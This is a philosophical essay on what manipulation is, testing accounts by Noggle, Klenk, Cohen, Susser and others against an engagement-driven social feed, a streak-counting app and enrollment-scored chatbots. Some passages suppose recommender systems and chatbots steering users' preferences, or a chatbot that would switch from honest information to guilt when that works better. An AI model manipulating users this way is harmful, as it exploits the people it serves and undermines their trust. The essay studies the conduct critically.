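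A companion paper, *All in one stroke?* (2021), found that people's general awareness didn't correlate with how likely they thought they were to be influenced, but those who recognized more of the designs thought they were less susceptible. This fits the suggestion that being told "an algorithm chose this" helps Alice less than knowing why a particular item appeared when it did. But the evidence is weak, because the survey asked people to estimate their own susceptibility rather than measuring their behavior. They may have been overconfident, since they tended to worry more about other people than about themselves. The survey also concerned purchases and privacy settings rather than lasting preferences.

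Suppose Sharely explains everything in March, when Alice already prefers going out. She was still in the dark all winter, so if the influence was manipulation, the explanation doesn't change that. But it might still restore the preference's authority. Susser and colleagues don't think an autonomous person has to examine all her motives, as long as she could give rough reasons that she endorses if she did reflect. Alice might read the explanation and say that she loves the music, has made friends and had been lonelier in October than she realized. She would then have a good claim to the preference as her own. Or she might be dismayed, resolve to go back to her French, and find that she is still restless at home every Friday. In that case she would not have made the preference her own, even though the influence would be just as open.

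A full explanation therefore gives Alice a chance to reconsider, but it doesn't by itself make her preference legitimate. Even her endorsement may not do so because, by Graff's reasoning, the same winter may have shaped the attitudes that lead her to endorse it.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Many philosophers think manipulation can be completely open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that she'll make her parents sick with fear. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. People ordinarily call what he does manipulative even though he need not be hiding anything, and much the same is true of nagging.

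Another of Klenk's cases is closer to Alice's. Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children. She knows exactly why the advertisements are there and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated, and that her awareness makes the case more disturbing.

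Susser and colleagues reply that some open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones. They also argue that an open influence is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that if she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on bad reasons. Ware argues similarly about parents who say that their child knows how to manipulate them. If they understood what the child was doing, he says, they may have been blackmailed, but they weren't manipulated.

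Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, shows that it is implausible to reclassify open manipulation as coercion. Drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why, and the tactic still works, but nobody would say that the companies coerce them. Knowing about an influence also usually gives a person more control over it, so if an open guilt trip were coercive, a hidden one would be even more so, and there would be little left to call manipulation.

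The other half of the dilemma doesn't fit Zaire's case. The advertisements aren't irresistible, but they don't seem to give her a bad reason to have children. They keep reminding her of the subject until her attitude begins to shift. Evidently, an influence can be resistible and fully visible without offering a reason, and the dilemma doesn't cover that possibility. Defenders of the hiddenness account can still insist that Zaire hasn't been manipulated, but they must either explain what else is wrong with the influence or accept that nothing is.

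Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car salesman secretly plays on a customer's pride and the customer notices, the salesman has not manipulated him, though he did exactly what he would have done to someone less observant. Klenk worries that this view encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies. One solution is to require only an attempt to hide the influence. Klenk thinks Susser and colleagues reject this. They do say that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware, but they also call attempted covertness central, and their idea of a manipulative practice lets them criticize the salesman whether or not he succeeds. The objection is therefore less damaging than the open cases, in which nobody tries to hide anything. Klenk himself proposes that manipulators don't care whether their methods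 reveal reasons to the person.

### Hiding the intention instead

Perhaps the manipulator hides his purpose rather than the influence. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, holds that political manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and allow him to deny them. One of Whitfield's examples is a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like utility bills. Recipients can see the letter, but they don't realize what it is for until they open it.

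This version can explain a case that is a problem for other bypassing accounts. Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that his life wouldn't be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully and kills himself. James relied on Jacques's reasoning rather than bypassing it. If this is manipulation, as Gorin believes, the obvious explanation is that James hid his reason for presenting the arguments.

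But some manipulators make no secret of their intentions. A teenager who nags for a new phone obviously wants a new phone. Whitfield replies that a manipulator need only be able to deny his intentions plausibly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging doesn't seem to depend on that. Bělohrad defends the hidden-influence view by arguing that a manipulator couldn't state his intentions outright and still succeed, even if the victim sees through him. Cohen answers that a mother who merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty would fail only because she had left out the guilt trip. He adds that some influences work even when fully announced. Placebo pills, for example, can help patients even when doctors tell them that the pills are placebos. But this is a doubtful case of manipulation in the objectionable sense, since the patients presumably want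 the pills to work.

For feeds, the test now depends on what the company leads users to believe about its purpose. If Telos presents Sharely as a way to keep up with friends while tuning it for time and clicks, it may be hiding its intentions. But Telos could fix this by disclosing its aims in one sentence on the sign-up page, and the feed would probably affect Alice in much the same way. Similarly, Zaire already knew that the advertisers wanted her money.

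Chatbots fit the hidden-intention version better. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice naturally assumes the advice is for her benefit. If a company presents the chatbot as an adviser but deliberately tunes it to bring people back, she is mistaken about its purpose, which affects how much she should trust it.

### Tastes that come from exposure

The loosest reading, on which any non-rational influence is manipulation, easily accounts for the cases of Janice and Zaire. It also counts Sharely as manipulative regardless of what Alice knew. But it covers much else, including influences that don't seem manipulative. A vivid picture on a cigarette pack may discourage smoking without telling the smoker anything new. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone took her toys is appealing to feeling at least as much as to fact.

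Tastes are an even bigger problem, because people seldom acquire them through argument. They come to like coffee, jazz or the sound of a language by drinking it or hearing it, often before they can say what they like about it. Suppose Alice's love of French began with an aunt who played French records. On the loose reading, her old preference for evenings with a grammar book would then be a product of manipulation, as would her new preference for concerts. That reading would give no reason to worry more about the feed's influence on her than about her aunt's.

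Defenders could adopt a broader idea of reason that includes feelings. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens smokers may help them appreciate a reason they already have to quit. Enjoying a concert is a good way to find out that concerts are enjoyable, so Alice's winter of nights out would count partly as learning. But some appeals to emotion are clearly manipulative, and the account was supposed to explain which ones, which it can't do just by broadening the idea of reason.

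Susser and colleagues can say that an unnoticed cause matters only if someone is deliberately using it. On this view, the aunt did not manipulate Alice if she played the records because she liked them. But suppose she played them to make Alice love French, and never mentioned it. Her influence was intentional and hidden, and it took advantage of a child's readiness to love what the adults around her love. Susser and colleagues could accept that this was manipulation and say that the benefits outweighed the harm. Even so, few people would think Alice's love of French was any less her own twenty years later.

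Raz's word "perverts" suggests a narrower view, on which a non-rational influence is manipulative only if it makes a person's thinking or feeling go wrong. The aunt's records and the health warnings needn't do that. Sharely's photographs did if they gave Alice a false idea of how her friends live, whether or not she knew how the algorithm had chosen them. But this view needs a standard for when a belief, feeling or desire has gone wrong, and the idea of bypassing reason doesn't provide one.

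## Manipulation as trickery: preferences that fall short of a standard

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposes standards of this kind. He starts with seemingly dissimilar cases. A swindler poses as a police officer to get at someone's savings. Iago stirs up Othello's jealousy. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. In an old story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students pay attention only when he steps towards the door, and he ends up lecturing from the hallway. Some of these cases involve lies and others don't, but Noggle thinks that in all of them someone tries to lead another person astray. In his view, there are ideals for what people believe, want and feel, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them, or fall further short than she already does.

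Philosophers call this a trickery account because it treats deception as one kind of manipulation. A manipulator may try to give someone a false belief, as a deceiver does, or a misplaced emotion or misguided desire.

### The ideals and Alice's evening

A belief should be true. If Alice concluded from the photographs on Sharely that her friends go out most nights, but they stay at home most nights, her belief fell short of this standard.

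A person making a decision should attend to all the relevant facts and nothing else. A manipulator can therefore work entirely with facts, by drawing attention to irrelevant ones or by supplying so many that the person overlooks the relevant ones. The photographs Alice saw were all genuine, but if they made her forget her plan to learn French, she was deciding how to spend her free time without considering something important.

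An emotion should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her, although mild sadness would be appropriate. Alice's dissatisfaction may also have been excessive. She might reasonably regret missing a party, but a few quiet weeks at home are hardly a reason to be unhappy with her whole life.

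A desire should match the person's beliefs about what she has most reason to do. If Alice still thought, as she paid for the tickets, that she ought to keep the weekend free for French, then her strongest desire didn't match her judgment, as happens when people give in to temptation.

The same methods can be innocent if they are meant to bring someone closer to the ideals. Noggle doesn't think it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. Nor does a therapist manipulate a patient by using conditioning to bring her desires into line with her own beliefs. This account is plausible in the case of the aunt who played French records to make Alice love the language. If she sincerely thought French was worth loving, she wasn't trying to lead Alice astray, even if she never mentioned her plan.

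But the ideals may be too high. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that even an interviewer who is impressed by a good suit falls short of them. In his later work, Noggle counts it as trickery when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, because this draws attention to something irrelevant to the merits of the food. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break may be sensible to take what is in front of him. Similarly, some post has to come first in a feed. If Cohen is right, a critic would have to show that Sharely's ranking gave Alice a false picture or crowded out something she needed to consider, not just that it affected what she noticed.

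The account may also miss some manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents, knowing that their anger will put off undecided voters. Their anger is appropriate, but Klenk thinks the politician has still manipulated them. Similarly, a feed could keep people watching by angering them with real injustices. Noggle could object if the injustices got more attention than they deserved, but not if the anger and the attention were both appropriate.

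### Whose standard counts

People often disagree about which facts are relevant and how angry or ashamed someone should be, so the test must specify which standard to use. Noggle considers an objective standard, the influenced person's standard and the influencer's standard, and chooses the influencer's.

Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, partly because of a parallel with lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely says the earth is flat isn't lying. Likewise, a manipulator tries to move a person away from what the manipulator thinks is ideal for her. Noggle's other reason is practical. It makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and an influencer can at least know what he thinks is ideal.

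On this view, sincere influencers never manipulate. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks the racist may be doing something worse. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion, Noggle answered that this isn't manipulation either, but he doubted that there are many such advertisers.

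Noggle says that to find out whether Smith acts manipulatively in making Jones angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. If Sharely's algorithm has no beliefs about how Alice should feel, the corresponding questions about it have no answers. Strictly speaking, Noggle's definition then implies that the algorithm didn't manipulate her, but only because it lacks the beliefs that manipulation requires. We can't infer from this whether the feed led her astray.

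Suppose one manager at Telos approves the ranking because she thinks young people spend too much time at home and need a push. She is helping Alice by her own standard, so she isn't manipulating her. If another manager approves the same ranking because it makes users more envious than they have any reason to be, he is manipulating Alice. Alice sees the same photographs and ends up with the same preference in either case.

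Most people at Telos probably fit neither description, since they want clicks and have no view about how envious Alice should be. Klenk thinks this is typical of manipulators, who want a person to do something and for whom any fault in her thinking is a side effect rather than the aim. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, proposes extending the trickery account to what Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The extended account could cover a company that doesn't care whether it leads users astray, but it may not cover an algorithm that can't care about anything.

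In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) credits Noggle's definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. Those debates are harder to avoid when the influencer is an optimizing system, because the standard then has to come from somewhere other than the influencer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna takes the objective approach. He suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that make the person's deliberation worse. Her deliberation must actually get worse, whatever the influencer thinks. To apply this to Alice, we would need to know how her friends actually spend their evenings, whether the photographs distorted her thinking, and whether anyone used such means intentionally.

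In 2014, Anne Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically against their self-interest or likely to be in the present circumstances. Her definition doesn't require anyone to intend this. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the influencer's standard and sometimes by an objective one.

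Barnhill's clause about self-interest matters in Alice's case. Excessive envy may typically be bad for people, since it makes them unhappy and leads them to spend money they would rather keep. But a lonely person who goes out because she is envious may make friends. Alice was probably manipulated if the comparison is with everyone who envies what they see online, but the answer is less clear if it is with people who had been at home alone for weeks. Because either kind of harm is enough, a good result for Alice doesn't rule out manipulation. If excessive guilt is typically bad for people, Irving's guilt trip could also count as manipulation, even though it keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner.

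Klenk thinks any theory that requires manipulation to be harmful leaves out some cases. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters believe what they should, and the result may be good for them, but Klenk thinks they have been manipulated.

An objective standard also invites paternalism. Such a standard is relatively harmless for beliefs, because how often Alice's friends go out is a matter of fact. For desires, someone has to decide whether concerts or French are a better use of an evening. If the answer is French, a feed that gradually trained Alice to lose interest in concerts, without telling her anything false, would count as improving her desires, even if she wanted to keep going to concerts. The company would have an excuse for steering her toward whatever desires it believed were objectively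 better.

Using Alice's own standard avoids this problem, because nobody else's opinion of concerts matters. In October she thought her free evenings were best spent on French, so a feed that drew her towards concerts was leading her away from what she considered ideal. But by March she thinks an evening out is usually the better choice, and the feed helped to change her mind.

If the March standard counts, a feed can pass the test by changing people thoroughly enough, much as the long-horizon recommender did in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. The October standard treats even learning from experience as going astray, which is also the drawback of using starting preferences as a baseline. Christian Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are a compromise, in which she would judge with the relevant information and enough time to deliberate, but her winter of nights out could affect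 that judgment too.

The test can use different standards for beliefs and desires. An objective standard seems right for beliefs, while the person's own standard at the time of the influence seems better for desires, as long as nobody treats every later change of mind as a fault. Combining these standards would at least allow criticism of a feed that has no beliefs of its own. It also fits Barnhill's later suggestion that identifying what is troubling about an influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition.

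### What could be wrong with a liking

A desire that rests on a false belief is the easiest case. Suppose Alice wants to go to a concert because she thinks all her friends will be there, but they won't. By Noggle's standard, only her belief is at fault, since her desire matches what she thinks she has reason to do. But the desire depends on the belief, so it should disappear when she learns the truth.

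It might not disappear. In October Alice wanted to go out partly because she thought everyone else did. Suppose she finds out in March that most of her friends had been at home all along, and she still prefers going out. The false belief helped to cause her preference but no longer supports it. She was tricked at the beginning, but by Noggle's ideals nothing is wrong with the preference she has now.

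Other desires rest on feelings or associations. In Noggle's example, an advertiser creates the impression, without lying outright, that a car will make its owner young and sexy. Someone may want the car because of that impression and lose interest once she sees that it is false. Similarly, if Alice goes out only to escape an unwarranted feeling that her life is inadequate, the trickery account can explain what is wrong.

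But suppose she just likes loud music, crowds and getting home late. It is hard to say what ideal this liking could fall short of. It isn't true or false, and it doesn't rest on a belief. Noggle's ideal for desires requires them to match her beliefs about what she has reason to do. But enjoying something is normally a reason to do it, so once she enjoys going out, she will probably believe she has a reason to go. A new taste therefore tends to satisfy the ideal, however she acquired it.

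Skinner's case shows how little the ideal can then rule out. Noggle thinks the students gave Skinner a faulty desire because he moved towards the door without believing he had any reason to. If they had trained him to enjoy standing near the door, he would have had a small reason to stand there, and it would be much harder to say what was wrong with his desire.

Cohen similarly finds the norms for desires and emotions much less clear than those for beliefs. He mentions persuading a partner to give a relationship another chance, and getting a friend to drop what she is doing and come on an adventure. Whether either leads the person astray depends on the people, their relationship and the situation. Brandon may know Alice well enough to tell when she needs a night out, whereas the algorithm relies on what people with similar profiles clicked on, which is much weaker evidence of what would be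 good for her.

A defender of the trickery account could say that a taste is faulty if it conflicts with something the person cares about more. In November, Alice may already enjoy going out but still think learning French matters more. If she goes out every night, her desires don't match her judgment. But the fault is in the strength of that desire relative to her others, not in the liking itself. Someone with the same taste and no plans for the evening wouldn't have this fault.

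So the account applies to a preference only insofar as the preference rests on something else, such as a belief, a feeling or a judgment about what matters. It can explain what was wrong with how Sharely got Alice to her first concert, but it is much less useful for judging the taste Alice developed by going to concerts and enjoying them, which is probably the larger part of her preference by March.

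Another of Cohen's cases suggests that someone can be manipulated even if their reasoning is faultless throughout. Gabby is indifferent between two options, A and D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne uses a little rational persuasion to move her to C, and later to D. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated Gabby by carrying out a plan that Gabby knew nothing about. A feed could lead Alice in the same way from a band she vaguely enjoys to a regular club night and then to going out most evenings. If each step suited her at the time, this would not be manipulation on the trickery account, although it might be on the hidden-influence account.

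### Nagging, streaks and notifications

The trickery account also has trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss and, as Noggle observes in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), don't seem to involve deception.

Technology can apply pressure just as openly. Suppose Alice is learning French with an app that counts how many days in a row she has practiced. At twenty to midnight, it notifies her that her 60-day streak is about to end. The notification is true, and she knows why the company sent it. If she ignores it, another arrives ten minutes later. She gets out of bed and does a lesson.

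On the pressure account, an influence is manipulative if it makes refusing worse for the person, but not so much worse that it amounts to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. To apply this test to the app, we need to know how much Alice minds losing the streak and how hard the notifications are to ignore. Most philosophers who write about pressure think it explains only some manipulation. Iago, for example, relies mainly on trickery.

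The amount of pressure also does not reliably distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares two ways of getting a man to give up his shoes. In one, a gang member threatens to beat him up unless he hands them over. In the other, a rich man offers him a million dollars for them, for his own amusement. The offer may be much harder to resist, yet people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

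Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why people use the same word for both. Noggle proposed an explanation in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and his book *Manipulation* (2025) defends a theory he calls the Mistake Account. According to this theory, manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gets them to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while manipulative pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia.

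Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works because people tend to overreact to the drawbacks an influencer attaches to refusing. If a drawback is large enough to make complying the better option, a person who complies is choosing sensibly, whether the influencer has offered her a fair bargain or coerced her. If the drawback is too small for that, complying is a mistake.

When Alice gets up at twenty to midnight to save her streak, she makes a mistake if she thinks it is silly to get up for the sake of a number, but not if she values an unbroken record more than ten minutes of sleep. The standard for akrasia is her own judgment, so we can identify the mistake without knowing what the app's designers believed. This gives the Mistake Account an advantage with optimizing systems. However, we can't identify the mistake from the app's data, because she completes the lesson in both cases.

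### Yielding without a mistake

Cohen objects that people can give in to manipulative pressure without making a mistake. In one of his examples, one partner in a couple wants to go camping and the other doesn't. The first calls out to the children to ask who wants to go, and they cheer. The reluctant partner correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. This looks like manipulation, but the partner who gives in acts sensibly and in line with his own judgment.

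Many apps could create the same situation. Suppose Alice and Brandon share a streak on Sharely, which ends for both of them if either misses a day. Brandon is proud of it. Alice thinks streaks are pointless, but she opens the app every evening because she doesn't want to let him down. The company has made opening the app the considerate thing to do, so Alice isn't being weak-willed, and on the Mistake Account the pressure on her doesn't seem to be manipulative.

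Noggle might reply that the company has maneuvered Alice rather than manipulated her. In 1996 he set aside cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances instead of her mind, and likened the difference to herding sheep versus riding a horse. Cohen thinks this line is hard to draw, and that excluding such cases no longer makes sense when so much of the debate is about the design of choices. The exclusion would be a particular problem when judging platforms, because much of what they do is arrange people's options.

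Cohen also thinks that giving in to some social pressure is part of living well with others, even when it isn't strictly optimal. People who never let friends talk them into anything would miss a lot. If he is right, Alice isn't necessarily making a mistake when Brandon wears her down about a Friday night. This is a strong objection to the claim that all manipulative pressure works through akrasia, but much of it still might. Cohen's criticisms address Noggle's earlier papers. De Marco and Davies report in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that Cohen's and Noggle's books came out within months of each other, and that the journal has scheduled commentaries on an exchange between them for March 2027.

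### When yielding becomes a preference

The Mistake Account is easiest to apply to single choices. Suppose Sharely sends Alice a notification about an event every evening in November. Each time, Alice thinks she should stay in and study, but she goes out. Her choice is akratic, meaning that she acts against her own judgment, so it is a mistake. By March she still goes out, but the choice is no longer akratic, because her judgment has changed to match what she does.

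The earlier choices may well have contributed to this change, since people tend to value an option more after choosing it. So a series of mistakes can produce a preference that isn't itself a mistake. Under Noggle's theory, the notifications in November can still count as manipulation, and her preference as partly a product of it. But the theory provides no obvious explanation of what is wrong with the preference now, unless something was also wrong with the way her judgment changed.

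Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulation can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Suppose Alice stops caring about French because she is tired of failing to study. That seems different from discovering that she likes music more, because she may have changed her judgment only to make it easier to live with her choices. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know why she changed her mind, and her own explanation might not be reliable.

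*Receptivity and the Will* (2009) discusses a different account of weakness of will, Richard Holton's, which may help. For Holton, a weak-willed person irrationally fails to stick to a resolution, and willpower is the ability to refuse to reconsider it. Suppose Alice resolved in October to keep Tuesdays for French. If she reopened the question every Tuesday when a notification arrived, and eventually gave up the plan, she may have been weak-willed even if she thought each time that going out was better. She wasn't weak-willed if she instead reviewed the plan one quiet Sunday and decided that she no longer wanted to learn French.

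This lets us criticize a change of judgment without deciding whether French is better than concerts. But it applies only to people who have made a resolution. Someone who had never planned her evenings could receive the same notifications and acquire the same preference without breaking any resolution.

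## Manipulation as indifference to the person's reasons

The bypassing and trickery accounts both focus on what the influenced person noticed, what she believed and whether she kept to her own judgment. Other philosophers look at how the influencer chose the method. An honest persuader picks an argument because it shows Alice something relevant to her decision. On this view, a manipulator picks whatever will get the result.

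### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". She concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that this doesn't follow, because someone who cares only whether a reason works will use a good one whenever it works better.

In one of Gorin's cases, a candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives to become US president. He is very skeptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at his public appearances. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones's plan depends on their ability to draw this conclusion, so he doesn't bypass their reasoning.

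Jones gives voters a false belief about himself, so the trickery account can condemn him too. Gorin therefore adds cases in which the influencer offers only good reasons. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if you read his journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. In another case, a candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which most of her supporters don't want. She uses polls to choose a popular platform, argues for it persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones.

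These cases make it plausible that people can use good reasons manipulatively. They are weaker evidence that indifference to reasons is what makes the influence manipulative, because both influencers also conceal a plan that their audience would want to know about. A defender of the hidden-influence account could say that the concealment makes it manipulative. A clearer case would be an influencer who hides nothing and still doesn't care whether his methods show people their reasons, and the advertisers who showed Zaire baby products come close to this.

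Gorin proposes that manipulative influence deliberately fails to track reasons, even when it works through the person's reasoning. The philosopher Michael Klenk has since developed a similar idea in a series of papers.

### Klenk's definition

In a 2021 paper, Klenk proposes that M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

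The first condition excludes accidents, and the second concerns the method rather than the goal. An earlier version, in Klenk's *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), includes the example of a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. He has good reasons to go to bed, but she didn't choose the promise to show him those reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulative, though not necessarily wrong.

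Someone can influence people without manipulating them, even without caring much about their lives. Klenk imagines a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer needn't care about the aims of everyone who passes. Klenk uses this example against a rival definition, close to Gorin's, under which people manipulate when they don't care whether the change they want in someone would be reasonable for that person.

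For Klenk, a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons without any argument, as long as it makes the person more likely to recognize her reasons and act on them. This sensibly implies that the aunt who played French records to make Alice love the language wasn't manipulating Alice if she chose them so that Alice could hear what was beautiful about French.

Whether a message is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose it, not on whether it succeeds in revealing reasons. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) writes that an honest explanation isn't manipulation even if it leaves people confused, but a message chosen for a purpose other than revealing reasons is, even if it happens to enlighten them. He compares this with deception, since a deceiver can accidentally lead someone to the truth. The 2023 version avoids a problem in one of his 2021 papers,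 which included a further condition that, read literally, would make a teacher manipulative whenever a pupil didn't understand an honest explanation.

Klenk's terminology has changed as well. In 2020 he called manipulation "careless" influence and explained that he didn't mean sloppy or negligent. In 2021 he used "negligent" as a technical term. He later settled on "indifferent" because "careless" suggested someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan meticulously (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*).

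More importantly, the later definitions rely less on the influencer's state of mind. Saying that someone disregards reasons suggests that he could have paid attention to them. In the later papers, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. Klenk allows an aim to be a function instead of a human intention. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a "watch next" suggestion on a video site. Its function may be to keep people watching, and if revealing reasons isn't part of that function, the suggestion is manipulative. The paper also describes software that tests several web designs and automatically installs the most successful one. The site's owner may want only more sales and never realize that the winning design tricks customers.

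If a function can replace an intention in this way, an algorithm can be manipulative without having a mind. Many philosophers would deny that it can, but the rest of Klenk's test can be applied to Alice's feed either way.

### What the test needs to know about Alice's feed

The indifference test depends on why Sharely showed Alice the photographs and then the advertisement. The relevant facts are what the algorithm's score measures, what the algorithm learned from earlier users, and what it would have shown her if different posts had scored better. Telos has access to most of this information, but Alice has almost none of it. The test doesn't depend on whether she knew what the algorithm was doing, whether her envy was excessive, or whether concerts are a better use of an evening than French.

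The algorithm chose the photographs because they tended to produce clicks. It would still have chosen them if they had given Alice no information about whether she had reason to go out, as long as they produced as many clicks. So a system scored only on engagement seems bound to fail the test.

In 2020 Klenk made the stronger claim that trying to maximize a behavior necessarily excludes any intention to reveal reasons for it. This seems too strong, because a company could maximize viewing time while forbidding the system to give people a misleading picture of their friends' lives. Klenk's 2023 paper tentatively suggests that revealing reasons needn't be the influencer's only or main motive, but that this motive must be robust enough to affect the choice of method in a range of circumstances. By this standard, Telos's rule would count for little if the company dropped it whenever it reduced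 clicks.

To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what the system showed a particular user with what it would have shown her if its aim had been to reveal her reasons. In Alice's case, the alternative feed might have included her friends' quiet evenings at home, or a reminder of why she wanted to learn French. A large difference between the two feeds would be a sign of indifference. But someone would first have to decide what Alice's reasons were, and Klenk acknowledges that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. People who disagree about whether concerts or French are a better use of her time may also disagree about what a reason-revealing feed would contain.

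Explaining each post to Alice would satisfy the hidden-influence account, but not necessarily this one. Telos might have tested several explanations and kept the one that made users trust the site most, whether or not it helped them understand anything. Klenk would count that explanation as manipulative too. He imagines an organization choosing between text and video to explain its algorithm. It manipulates people if it chooses video to win their favor, but not if it chooses video because they learn more that way. Its reason for being transparent in the first place doesn't matter, so Telos could disclose things purely for profit without manipulating anyone, as long as it chose its explanations because they helped users understand.

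The first condition of Klenk's definition is hard to apply to lasting preferences. Sharely's algorithm aims at clicks, so the test most clearly shows that it manipulated Alice into clicking. Whether it also manipulated her into preferring nights out may depend on how far ahead it optimizes. If it optimizes only for immediate clicks, any change in her tastes is a by-product, which the definition seems to exclude as accidental. If it optimizes for clicks over a longer period, it might choose the photographs partly because of the taste they help create. Both algorithms could show Alice exactly the same posts, but only the second would have aimed to change her preference.

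### When sound arguments are what works

Suppose a language school scores its chatbot on how many people enroll in a French course. The chatbot tries flattery, guilt, countdown clocks and accurate information. Accurate information works best on people like Alice, so the chatbot tells her how long learners at her level usually take to read a novel in French, what the course costs and how many students finish it. Alice checks these claims, thinks about them for a week and enrolls. By the end of the course, she prefers an evening with a French novel to a concert.

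Klenk's account implies that the chatbot manipulated her. Klenk discusses a similar case in which Cronometer, a nutrition app, emails customers about what most users do. An email might say, for example, that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. This may give customers a reason to log something. But if giving reasons just happens to be the most reliable way to get people to act, Klenk thinks it is more accurate to say that the method was chosen to get as many people as possible to act. A system that reveals reasons only as a means to something else is still indifferent to those reasons.

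Klenk's own tests don't clearly support this verdict. Under one from 2021, an influencer counts as a persuader rather than a manipulator if it would have chosen a different method had this one not revealed any reasons. Alice is careful, so she would have ignored the chatbot's claims if they had been irrelevant or false, and so would people like her. The chatbot would then have learned to use something else, so it passes this test. It also passes the test that compares its messages with those of a system that aims to reveal reasons, because the messages could be identical.

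The difference appears if we change the audience. If people like Alice started responding better to guilt, the chatbot would switch to guilt. Its honesty depends entirely on how its users respond, so its motive to reveal reasons isn't robust in the sense Klenk (2023) suggests. Engineers could check this by training the chatbot on simulated users who are easily made to feel guilty.

This is a good reason not to trust the chatbot, but it's less clear that the chatbot has manipulated Alice. She received the same information that a conscientious teacher would have given her, and the school could have told her exactly how it tunes the chatbot. We might say that the chatbot is liable to manipulate people but has not manipulated her. Klenk would probably disagree. He imagines a political trickster who switches to good arguments after discovering that voters are rational and well informed. Klenk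 thinks this would still be manipulative, because the trickster cares only about what works. But we may feel this partly because we know about the trickster's past and suspect that he's hiding something. The intuition is weaker for a chatbot that has only ever used sound arguments and whose owner is open about how it works.

### Suits, songs and novels

The most common objection to the indifference account is that it counts too many things as manipulative. Klenk agrees that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation, but his definition seems to imply that it is, because the candidate chooses the suit for the good impression it makes. Klenk could say that the suit shows the candidate is taking the interview seriously, which gives the interviewer a reason to hire him. But a candidate who would have worn the suit even if it didn't show this still doesn't seem manipulative.

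Music and fiction raise the same problem. A composer adds strings to a film score because they make audiences cry, and a novelist ends a chapter on a cliffhanger so that people will keep reading. Some art reveals reasons in Klenk's broad sense, as a novel may when it helps a reader understand why her father never talks about the war. But a band may choose a rhythm simply because it gets people dancing. People do call some film scores manipulative, but usually only those that try to force a feeling the film doesn't justify.

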